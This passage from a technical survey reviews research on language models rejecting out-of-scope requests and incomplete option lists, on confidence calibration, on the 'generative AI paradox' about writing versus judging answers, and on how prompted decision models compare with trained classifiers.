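ChatGPT's 32% and Haiku's 86% come from tests with different kinds of out-of-scope requests, so the rise doesn't measure two years of progress. Wang and colleagues took theirs from the same bank's list, so the model had to distinguish a customer asking about one kind of failed top-up from customers asking about several others. Larson and colleagues collected requests that an assistant might get on any subject, and a question about sports teams is not close to any of the 150 intents. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so Haiku may have seen some of it in training. But Haiku's result shows that an LLM can reject out-of-scope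 requests even when given a list of 150 intents.

### Shortening the list and passing on uncertain cases

If long lists of labels make an LLM less accurate, one remedy is to shorten the list. Because a small trained classifier answers in milliseconds, several systems use one for the easy messages and send only the uncertain ones to an LLM.

Arora and colleagues ran each query through their small classifier several times, with random parts of the classifier switched off, and sent the query to the LLM if the answers varied. On five of their six datasets, the classifier combined with Claude 3 Haiku took 55% as long as Haiku alone, with an average F1 score of 0.740 compared with 0.760. The loss in F1 was larger on the sixth dataset, where the test queries differed most from the training examples. This method doesn't make an LLM any better at rejecting queries that fit none of the labels.

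Another method from Zaera and colleagues makes the relative judgement first and the absolute one second, as in the line-up experiment with students. They first had the LLM pick the closest intent, with no option to reject. Then they compared the LLM's internal numbers for the query with its numbers for known examples of that intent, and rejected the query if the match was poor. They report that this raised Mistral 7B's average F1 score on three datasets from 0.566 to 0.752. On PowerPlay11, it caught 95.0% of the out-of-scope messages but got only 41.1% of the in-scope ones right, which is worthwhile only for a chatbot that gets mostly unsupported requests.

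Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, used BERT's output to shorten the list of intents given to an LLM. When BERT was uncertain, they gave the LLM only BERT's most probable intents, enough to add up to 85% of the probability, plus "out of scope". This cut the list by about half for conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot and by about 80% for dialogue from television shows.

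The results were mixed. On the hospital conversations, a DeepSeek-R1 model's F1 score for out-of-scope utterances rose from 35.9 with the full list to 45.0. On the television dialogue, it fell from 35.1 to 29.5, while BERT on its own scored 49.4. The hospital gain is uncertain, because the published percentages imply that the test set had only 27 out-of-scope utterances. People who had seen ten examples per intent scored 62.8 on the television dialogue, which is higher than any of the models but still low. Many lines in the dialogue plausibly fit more than one intent.

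Shortening the list can also remove the right intent. In preliminary checks, the right intent stayed on the list a little over 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, an LLM that correctly rejected every intent on the shortened list would be marked wrong.

Zaera and colleagues built their system around a classifier that already handled tens of thousands of customer interactions a day. When the classifier was uncertain about a message, the system sent it to Llama 3.1 8B with descriptions of the classifier's top three intents and the option "out of scope". They also trained Llama for this task, using five messages per intent. Each message appeared once with the classifier's top three intents and once with three wrong intents, where the correct answer was "out of scope", so the training needed no real out-of-scope messages.

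On 6,492 real messages to their own system, all sent to Llama, this training raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. In-scope accuracy also rose, from 76.8% to 85.6%, so Llama was not simply rejecting more messages. This agrees with Marín's experiments, in which lists without a correct option accounted for most of ZeroPoint's ability to reject. However, about half of the messages Llama rejected had a listed intent, both before and after training. In-scope accuracy also fell by five or six points on two of three public datasets.

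Without the training, Llama did not help. Sending it every message instead of only the most uncertain ones lowered the overall F1 score from 0.831 to 0.748.

### Support tickets with the right queue removed

The best evidence on current models comes from Marín, who compared ZeroPoint with eleven other systems, including the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models. Each system received the same 900 cases, 300 in each of three tests, with a list of 4 to 9 options per case. In half of the cases in each test, no option was correct. The right answer was then to reject the list, which the hosted LLMs could do by choosing "None of these".

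A language model wrote part of one test, which mixed everyday requests with support tickets. The other two tests used support tickets that had to go to the right queue, meaning the team that handles such problems. In one of them, Marín removed the correct queue from half of the lists. In the other, half of the texts were film reviews or newsgroup posts unrelated to any queue. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

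| System | Everyday requests and tickets | Tickets, own queue removed in half | Tickets, half replaced by unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7 | 17.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.7 | 16.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.0 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 92.7 | 19.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.3 | 20.3 | 62.3 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 88.0 | 21.7 | 66.0 |
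| ZeroPoint | 76.7 | 22.3 | 61.7 |

Each test left out the right queue in half of the cases, so a program that always answered "none" would score 50%. Every system did far worse than that, and the strongest LLMs did slightly worse than ZeroPoint, whose files take up 89 megabytes.

The 19% covers both the tickets whose queue was listed and those whose queue was missing, so the fall from 93% doesn't prove that leading models cannot reject a list. Opus made 56 correct decisions in 300 cases. Even if all 56 were on the 150 tickets whose queue was listed, it found the right queue for at most 37% of them. For Sol the limit is 42%. The models therefore did badly even when the right queue was listed, and a model that can't identify the right queue can hardly detect that it is missing.

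The test with unrelated texts allows an estimate of the score on each half. Opus got 209 cases right there, and at most 150 of those were unrelated texts, so it found the right queue for at least 59 of the 150 real tickets, or 39%. If it did about as well on the real tickets in the other test, they would account for all 56 of its correct decisions, and it would have rejected almost none of the incomplete lists. By the same reasoning, Sol made at most about 16 correct rejections out of 150. These numbers are only approximate because the two tests use different lists.

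Opus probably rejected so few because the queues overlap and an outsider can't tell from their names how the company divides the work. After Marín trained ZeroPoint further on 1,000 labelled tickets, the share of tickets for which it ranked the right queue first rose from 24.3% to 39.7%. Its score for separating tickets with a listed queue from tickets without one rose from 0.51 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before that training, ZeroPoint could already reject clearly unrelated texts, which it separated from real tickets almost perfectly (0.99), but it lacked the company's rules for telling queues apart. The LLMs probably lacked them too, since they also saw only the names.

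### How confident the models said they were

The Claude and GPT models made about the same number of correct decisions, but the GPT models were far more likely to report high confidence in a wrong choice. Marín counted how often a system chose an option with a confidence of at least 0.9 when no option was correct. On the tickets whose own queue was missing, GPT-6.1 Sol did this 66.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 0.7%. The other GPT models did so 52.7% and 61.3% of the time, and the other Claude models 2.0% and 4.7%. Even on the everyday test, Sol made such errors on 9.3% of the lists without a correct option, compared with 2.0% for Opus.

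For a company that sends doubtful tickets to its staff, confident errors matter more than a few points of accuracy. Most of Sol's wrong choices would have gone through unchecked. But a low rate of confident errors is not enough, because a model that never assigns high probabilities would also achieve it. Strands Decider, a small open decision model, made no confident errors in any test, but it gave only 37% of its correct answers a probability of 0.9 or more, so its users would have to check most of the correct answers too.

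### Decision models on lists with no correct choice

Inputs that fit none of the labels are especially troublesome for decision models, which have spread since September 2026, because these models' probabilities for the listed choices always sum to 1. A developer typically sets a threshold and lets the program act on any choice whose probability is above it. OpenAI recommends thresholds for routing, filtering and review. Acting on a threshold is safe only if every probability stays below it when all the choices are wrong.

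*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* tested this with Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions on three kinds of task:

- In MetaTool, the model picks the software tool that a request needs. Of its 4,287 requests, 995 have no correct tool.
- In HotpotQA, the model picks the passages that support the answer to a question.
- In a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the model reads the facts and picks which of ten articles the state violated. In 153 of the 1,000 cases, it violated none of them.

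Some incomplete lists contained random choices from elsewhere in the dataset. Others contained the example's own wrong choices, which are usually on the same subject. The researcher used both kinds with and without the choice "none of the above".

| List without a correct choice | Mean confidence without a "none" choice (Jev / d1 / Luna) | Selected "none" when offered (Jev / d1 / Luna) |
|---|---|---|
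| Random tools | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 95% / 98% / 93% |
| Random passages | 0.58 / 0.49 / 0.71 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| The question's own wrong passages | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.65 | 84% / 88% / 79% |
| Legal articles | 0.83 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 37% / 7% / 17% |

Without a "none" choice, Jev and d1 chose a tool from every list. Their average confidence reached 0.78 even when the tools were random, so a threshold of about 0.7 would have let through many plainly wrong choices. When "none" was available, the same models almost always chose it for random tools. They evidently had the information needed to reject these lists, and the high probabilities came from having to divide the total probability among the listed tools.

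Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, found a similar effect in Jev with only two choices. The test used statements whose probability of being true followed from the facts given. Jev's probabilities were off by 0.24 on average when it chose between "True" and "False", and by 0.08 when it answered the same items through its separate yes/no function. Porcedda suggests that Jev gives some weight to a third answer, "uncertain", and that the two-way choice drops this answer and rescales the other two. A correction based on this idea halved the error, but Porcedda fitted it to the same data. The improvement therefore shows that the distortion is regular, but a hidden third answer is only one possible cause.

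GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer. It refused 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of random choices, with and without a "none" choice. In a follow-up on one refused request, it answered when the researcher added a fitting passage or a "none" choice, which suggests that it refused because nothing fitted. But Luna gives no reason when it refuses, and it also refused 5% of the lists of five copies of a correct choice, so a program can't safely treat a refusal as "none of these".

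Adding a "none" choice solves most of the problem for random lists but very little of it for the legal ones. The court cases are difficult because they reached the court when somebody claimed that a state had violated one of these articles, so the facts nearly always resemble a violation. To choose "none", a model has to reach the court's conclusion that the claim failed.

The HotpotQA results show that a shared subject alone does not make wrong passages hard to reject. One question asks which of two tennis players is older, and most of the wrong passages are about tournaments in which one of them played. The models still rejected between 79% and 88% of lists of such passages. They could check whether a passage gave a date of birth, much as they could check whether a calculated number was on the list. With legal articles, ticket queues and overlapping bank intents, there is no such fact to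 check, so the model must judge where one category ends and the next begins.

### Near misses and unrelated inputs

In tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT made an error typical of near misses. A customer asked, "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" No listed intent covered cancelled top-ups, and ChatGPT chose the one about charges for topping up by bank transfer. An unrelated input, such as a film review, would have been much easier to reject.

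Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, looked for this difference in the internal numbers of open LLMs rather than asking the models for an answer. They applied five simple detection methods and set each method's threshold so that it rejected only about 5% of ordinary in-scope inputs.

| In-scope inputs | Inputs to reject | Rejected, range over five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation dataset | 81–100% |
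| Travel requests | Banking requests | 37–94% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0–40% |
| 38 BANKING77 intents | The other 39 BANKING77 intents | 4–18% |

For the BANKING77 intents, the weakest methods rejected no more of the unsupported messages than of the supported ones. The newsgroup posts are an exception to the pattern, because the methods mostly accepted the sentence pairs even though these had nothing to do with the posts. Newsgroup posts cover so many subjects and styles that few other texts may look unfamiliar by comparison. The BANKING77 result also needs confirming, because the paper elsewhere reports far better separation for that dataset with a similar method (0.96 against 0.45, where 0.5 is chance).

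Li and colleagues then had another LLM reword in-scope BANKING77 messages without changing what the customer wanted. Three of the five methods rejected 73% to 100% of the reworded messages but only 9% to 18% of the messages with an unsupported intent, so they were reacting to unfamiliar wording. In the tests on film reviews and translated news, wording and subject change together, so such a method can score almost perfectly without detecting what a message is about.

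A bank gets far more questions about cancelled top-ups than it gets film reviews. If its engineers test a system only on random texts such as film reviews, they will overestimate how often it rejects the unsupported requests that customers send. Some errors also do more harm than others. A ticket misrouted to a related queue usually reaches someone who can pass it on, but an automatic reply on the wrong topic, such as bank-transfer charges, gives the customer a plausible answer to a question they didn't ask.

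## Generating an answer and recognising a correct one

Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have improved text generation at the expense of discriminative ability. If so, a model could write excellent answers and still be poor at recognising them, and its failures to reject bad lists would be one sign of this. The idea sounds plausible partly because researchers call LLMs "generative" models, but "generative" has two meanings.

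### Two meanings of "generative"

In statistics, "generative" and "discriminative" describe two ways to build a classifier. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label *y* given the text *x* directly. A generative classifier learns what texts with each label look like and how common each label is, and then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}$$

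Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "prize" appears in 10% of spam and 1% of other mail. A generative classifier that uses only that word would calculate from these frequencies that a message containing it has a 91% chance of being spam (0.05 / 0.055). A discriminative classifier would learn to predict the 91% without learning how often the word appears in each kind of mail.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared a simple discriminative classifier with a simple generative one. Given enough training examples, the discriminative classifier made fewer errors. The generative one could level off at its higher error rate with far fewer examples, so it sometimes did better on small training sets. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of network behind LLMs,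 and found that this pattern differed between architectures and training methods.

"Generative" and "discriminative" also describe tasks. A generative task requires producing an answer, and a discriminative task requires choosing the right answer or judging whether a given one is right. Ng and Jordan's generative classifier sorted inputs into classes, so it performed only discriminative tasks. An LLM performs both kinds by predicting tokens. When prompted for a label, it computes the probability of each label given the text, as a discriminative classifier does. The 2001 result concerns how many labelled examples a classifier needs, so it gives no reason to expect that a model that can write a correct answer will fail to recognise one.

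### The Generative AI Paradox

The best-known evidence for such a failure is from 2023. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to imitate expert work directly, so they can produce it without understanding it, whereas people nearly always need to understand a subject first. Their hypothesis compares models with people. For a task *t*, let *g* be performance at generating answers and *u* performance on a test of understanding:

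$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \varepsilon$$

Here ε is a reasonably large margin. The hypothesis can hold even if a model is better at selecting answers than at generating them, as long as people who generate answers as well as the model are better than it at selecting them.

For text, the researchers used 13 datasets of dialogue, reading, summaries and everyday reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first wrote answers, which crowd workers marked as acceptable or not. The crowd workers also marked the datasets' own human-written answers, which gave a human score for generation. Both the models and crowd workers then did a paired selection task, picking the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at generating but lost to them at selecting. On seven, both models did.

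Harder wrong options widened the gap. When choosing a summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time if the wrong summaries belonged to other articles, but only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. GPT-4 had written those harder summaries from altered versions of the article, while a person had written the correct one. In a separate comparison, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for their style and detail. GPT-4 may have chosen some wrong summaries for the same reasons, so its 19% score may not be due only to missed errors.

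The two scores also use different standards, because any acceptable answer counts as correct in the generation task, but only one listed answer does in the selection task. These were closed-label tests, in which a correct option was always listed, so they don't measure whether a model can recognise that every option is wrong.

For images, Midjourney generated four pictures for each written description and succeeded if one of them matched. OpenCLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, then chose which of two pictures better matched the description. The table gives the success rates for four sets of descriptions.

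| Descriptions | Midjourney drew a match | OpenCLIP chose correctly | People chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (ordinary scenes) | 85.0 | 81.7 | 92.9 |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts, positions) | 80.4 | 85.3 | 99.3 |
| T2ICompBench (combined attributes) | 71.2 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| DrawBench (rare words, long text) | 62.6 | 84.5 | 100.0 |

People chose better than OpenCLIP on all four sets. West and colleagues assumed that people would draw worse than Midjourney, but did not test this. Midjourney also did the drawing while OpenCLIP did the choosing, so the gap is weak evidence about whether one model can create what it cannot recognise.

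*GuessBench* (2025) tested both abilities in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model produced an acceptable picture of a Minecraft building for 80% of the words, but guessed the word from a building only 40% of the time. Again the standards differ, since many pictures can show a windmill but only one word is the right guess.

West and colleagues also questioned models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends, after years of "sketching designs", decide to build a house, and one of them, Bob, draws the plan. Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered "once". The researchers marked this wrong because of the earlier years of sketching, although the story describes only one sketch by Bob. But when the instructions were precise, such as to write a sentence with particular words in the third, seventh and tenth places, GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its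 sentence met the conditions than at writing one that did.

These results are for models from 2023, and the comparison with people has since changed on at least one visual task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best models tell AI-generated portraits from real photographs more accurately than the average adult of any age tested. Claude Fable 5 identified every fake from both image generators in the test. The pictures had been online for months, in folders that revealed which were fake, so some models may have seen them in training.

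### Marking answers and choosing among them

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues had models answer 905 trivia questions and then grade one another's answers without an answer key. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and graded 80% of the other models' answers accurately. Most of that difference came from grading one weak model, Vicuna-13B, which often followed its answer with invented questions. GPT-4 graded 64% of Vicuna's answers accurately, compared with 88% of GPT-3.5's and 87% of those from Google's PaLM 2.

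A better test of the paradox is how models mark answers to questions they got right themselves. According to the published counts, GPT-4 accepted 79% of the correct answers and rejected 80% of the wrong ones. GPT-3.5 accepted 86% of the correct answers but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones, so it tended to accept wrong answers, much like the models that labelled wrong exam options true.

Oh and colleagues also count the opposite case as paradoxical, where GPT-4 accepts a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. It accepted 35 of 45 such answers from other models. This need not be a fault, since people often recognise a name they could not recall. It could also reflect a general tendency to accept answers.

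Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model write several answers to a question and then choose the best. They compared the chosen answer's score with that of a random answer from the same set. The table gives both scores, in percent, for some of the models, with the random answer's score first.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Trivia | Questions that invite common errors |
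|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 13.3 → 14.4 | 28.7 → 34.5 | 20.1 → 26.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 → 22.1 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 31.3 → 36.1 |

Choosing brought a statistically significant gain in only 2 of the 56 comparisons that didn't involve the two Flan models, which the researchers tested separately. Chance alone would produce about that many if choosing never helped.

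However, the experiment left little room for choosing to improve the score, because a model's choice makes no difference when its answers to a question are all right or all wrong. GPT-4 Turbo was right 93.6% of the time in mathematics, so most of its sets of answers probably contained no wrong one. The wrong answers were also ones the model rated as likely. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, choosing was much more accurate than picking at random.

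A simpler check is whether a model's judgements are consistent with its own answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. To prevent a model from passing by approving everything, they had it produce both right and wrong answers, or shuffled the options it had to judge. GPT-4 was consistent 95.3% of the time on trivia and 75.6% on arithmetic, compared with 50% for random replies.

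When a model's answer and its judgement of that answer disagree, the disagreement does not show which was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the result became 52. It offered 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which is 61, and then correctly judged its own answer false. The test counts this as inconsistent, although only the answer was wrong.

Agreement can also improve without better judgement. *RankAlign* (2025) trained models so that the probabilities they gave to answers matched their yes/no judgements more closely. On a task about word categories, agreement became nearly perfect, but a measure of how well Gemma 2's judgements separated right from wrong answers fell from 97 to 93.5. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B, a small open model, only on cases where its answer and its judgement agreed, without marking which were correct. Agreement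 rose from 60% to 93%, and this time both the answers and the judgements became more accurate.

### Tasks that are easier to check

Some problems are easier for anyone to check than to solve. Checking a completed sudoku only requires confirming that the printed digits are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains every digit once, while solving it may require many false starts.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether LLMs benefit from this difference, using 37 open models and nine tasks. They measured how much a second model improves results by filtering the first one's answers:

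$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest for sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and smaller for science and general knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Choosing a bank's label for a message is more like answering the knowledge questions, because it depends on knowing what the bank means by each label.

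Models gained little from checking their own answers. A checker was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what the checker would have written. That would help explain Jiang and colleagues' results, and it means that a model may detect errors in general but miss its own.

Checking long proofs is harder. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps from 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and models then graded the same steps. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps, was 86.5% for GPT-5 and 56.2% for GPT-4.1. The paper's figures imply that GPT-4.1 approved about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the incorrect ones.

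Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at grading these solutions than at writing them. Only 4 of its own 72 solutions were entirely correct, but it distinguished flawless solutions from flawed ones with a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Facts can also be easier to recognise than to generate. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked whether a particular score was right, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones, an average accuracy of 84%. Guessing cannot explain the difference. If the model could judge a share *k* of the scores correctly and guessed at random on the rest, its average accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 84% therefore gives a *k* of 68%, which is still higher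 than the 50% of scores it generated correctly.

This seems to conflict with the small gains Lu and colleagues found on knowledge questions, but the wrong answers in their test came from other models and were probably more tempting than an altered score. Davidson and colleagues saw the effect of tempting answers in a test on weekly music charts. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later.

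### What generated errors imply about judgement

A mathematical result also counts against the paradox. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model's rate of generated errors is tied to how well its own probabilities separate valid answers from errors. They build a judge from the model, which calls a response valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. If the training data contain no errors, then

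$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that the model responds to a prompt with an error.
- err with the subscript "iiv", for "is it valid", is the judge's error rate on a test in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors.
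- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid responses and of plausible errors for a prompt *c*. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses for any prompt by the smallest number of errors. The judge's threshold is one divided by that smallest number.
- δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

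One example is a model that has to state people's birthdays. For 60% of people, it gives the right date a probability of 1, and for the other 40%, it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or 0.005. The threshold is 1/364, slightly more than the 1/365 probability the model gives each date when it guesses.

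The judge therefore rejects every date for the people whose birthdays the model doesn't know, which is correct for the random errors but wrong for the true dates. If all valid responses in the test are true dates, the judge wrongly rejects 40% of them, which is 20% of the whole test. The responses above the threshold have a total probability of 0.6 under both the model and the training data, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the rate of generated errors is then at least 2 × 0.20 − 0.005, or 39.5%. The actual rate is 0.40 × 364/365, or 39.9%.

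The inequality also limits how bad the judge can be, so in this sense generating is at least as hard as judging. If a well-calibrated model rarely generates errors on questions with many possible wrong answers, its probabilities must separate valid answers from random errors well.

The theorem does not rule out the failures that West and colleagues saw, because its judge relies on the probability the model gives an answer, not on its replies to questions. ChatGPT could give 15 a high probability as the answer to 7 + 8 and still reply "False" when asked whether 15 is correct. The judge is also tested on random errors rather than plausible ones, and δ tends to be small only at the end of the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well at that point and less well after reinforcement learning.

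Short lists need another version, because with one right option out of four the fraction alone would be 1/3. For questions with at least *C* options, exactly one of them correct, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any judge of this type could reach with any model from the same family and any threshold. With the 77 intents of BANKING77, the factor is 1.97. If the best judge were wrong 10% of the time, the model would choose a wrong intent for at least 19.7% of messages. The theorem requires every list to include a correct option, so it doesn't cover removal tests.

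### Whether training to generate weakens judgement

Researchers could test whether generative training weakens classification by training pairs of models with the same size and data but different training goals, then comparing how well they classify. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) comes close to this test. Each pair has a decoder, which learns to predict the next word, as LLMs do, and an encoder, which learns to fill in hidden words, as BERT does. The encoders were better at classification and the decoders at generation, and further training with the opposite goal did not easily remove the difference.

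For a model of a given size, then, learning to predict the next word seems to put it at a disadvantage. But an encoder can also use the words on both sides of a gap, so the training goal may not be the only cause. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares next-word prediction with filling in masked words, in models with the same architecture, size and data, and reports that next-word prediction does well on certain tasks. Its main results are for models with 610 million parameters, far smaller than the LLMs in this dispute.

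Jiang and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models. Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which did not learn mainly by predicting the next word, both gained four to six points when they chose among their own answers to trivia and to questions that invite common errors. The researchers warn that these models also differ from the others in their data and other parts of their training.

None of this confirms Xu and colleagues' suspicion that a model loses discriminative ability as it gets better at generating. Lu and colleagues compared two families of Qwen models before and after training for reasoning. After the training, the models solved more problems and were more useful for checking the answers of other model families. But when they checked their own answers, they accepted more wrong ones and were less useful.

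The clearest evidence that models are not generally worse at recognising a correct answer than at generating one comes from Davidson and colleagues. They trained eight open models on plain statements of 150 made-up facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a certain disease. The training included no questions or examples of judging an answer. The models still learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and when further training on other subjects made them forget, recognition lasted longer.

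The same experiment shows how such training can leave a model unable to reject an answer. When the researchers changed the answer in every statement and continued training, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. The training included no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

None of these studies tested Xu and colleagues' suspicion directly, which would mean following a large model through training and measuring at each stage how well it writes answers, picks labels from complete lists and rejects incomplete ones.

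## Comparison with trained classifiers, and evidence that scores are too low

When the gold label is on the list, LLMs still usually score below classifiers trained on the task's labels, as they do on BANKING77. But part of the gap can come from wrong gold labels and the test format, so some scores understate what LLMs can do.

The broadest recent comparison is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, which took 24 papers from 2024 to 2026 and replaced each paper's method with the decision model Jev. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no worked examples. It matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a shortfall of up to half a point as a match. Those 12 include all 8 test sets where the original method had not learned from the paper's labelled data, and 4 of the 38 where it had.

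The table gives accuracy for the first task and macro-F1 for the others, in percent. The prompted LLMs are those tested in the original papers, so most are old.

| Task | Labels | Jev | Prompted LLM | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a scientific paper | 53 | 79.0 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Requests to an assistant (from CLINC150) | 76 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 95.7 |
| Whether advice is unsafe | 2 | 78.4 | 74.4 | 96.5 |
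| Purpose of an edit to a paper | 5 | 66.7 | 37.0 | 84.3 |
| Opinion expressed in a social media post | 3 | 60.7 | 49.9 | 81.2 |

The method that Jev beat on scientific subjects had learned from only a few examples. The researchers picked 15 of the 24 papers because they expected them to be hard, so Jev might do better on a more typical selection.

### How much training data a classifier needs

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on increasing numbers of labelled examples until it outscored Jev. The scores are macro-F1, in percent.

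| Dataset | Labels | Jev | DeBERTa, all training data | Examples needed to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100–250 |
| Financial PhraseBank (financial news) | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250–500 |
| TREC-6 (types of question) | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000–2,500 |
| HWU64 (assistant requests) | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500–5,000 |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | More than 14,939 |

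A trained classifier needs examples of every category. With a hundred training examples, 50 of the 150 intents in CLINC150 had none, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. On HateXplain, one or two hundred examples are enough for a classifier to learn how the annotators distinguished hateful posts from merely offensive ones. Jev and two other decision models labeled far more posts hateful than the annotators did.

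The near-tie on CLINC150 depends on using a short list of intents. On the two intent datasets, Iqbal and colleagues offered only 18 to 22 intents at a time, always including the correct one. With the full list, Jev trailed the best trained system by about six points.

Other comparisons give a similar range. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Pecher and colleagues in which trained models needed about 100 examples on average to match prompted LLMs, but sometimes thousands to beat them on tasks with two labels. The paper also cites a study in which a simple classifier trained on 189 examples beat every LLM that was given no examples. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) cites a test on computer network traffic in which classifiers trained on 8,000 records beat Jev in every week tested. In contrast, *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025) reports that prompted LLMs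 were competitive with a trained model on three tasks that involved sorting software requirements.

In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) gave all three kinds of system the same test items, which few earlier studies had done. According to Iqbal and colleagues, the systems' ranking depended on whether labelled examples of the task existed.

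Labelled examples can also help when the model isn't trained on them. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* used 500 labelled examples, plus some for validation, to search for better questions to ask Jev, then combined Jev's answers into a label with a simple formula. On the social media posts, this raised the score from 60.7 to 77.0, which closed about 80% of the gap to the paper's method. Across 13 tasks, it closed a median of 72% of the gap. Training a BERT-style classifier on the same examples closed 59%, and training a small set of weights added to Qwen3.8-27B closed 97%. An LLM trained for the task can therefore nearly match a specialised method that learned from far more data.

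Unstated labelling rules were the main suspected cause of Jev's shortfalls. In one dataset, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, even if the posts didn't call for violence. They gave 150 test posts this label, while Jev's answers, based on the label's literal meaning, gave it to 85. Adding sentences that stated such rules raised scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for the full set of improved questions. This supports the explanation, but most of the gain had other causes.

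A score lowered by an unstated rule is accurate for a company that wants its own rules applied. But it is too low as a measure of whether the model understood the post, because a careful reader with the same instructions would make the same mistake.

### Decision models against LLMs that reason

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared decision models, which answer immediately, with LLMs that reason first. On 10,938 questions from subjects such as law, medicine and the use of software tools, the strongest decision models came within about two points of the best LLMs.

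The comparison also covered calibration, which the researchers measured with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

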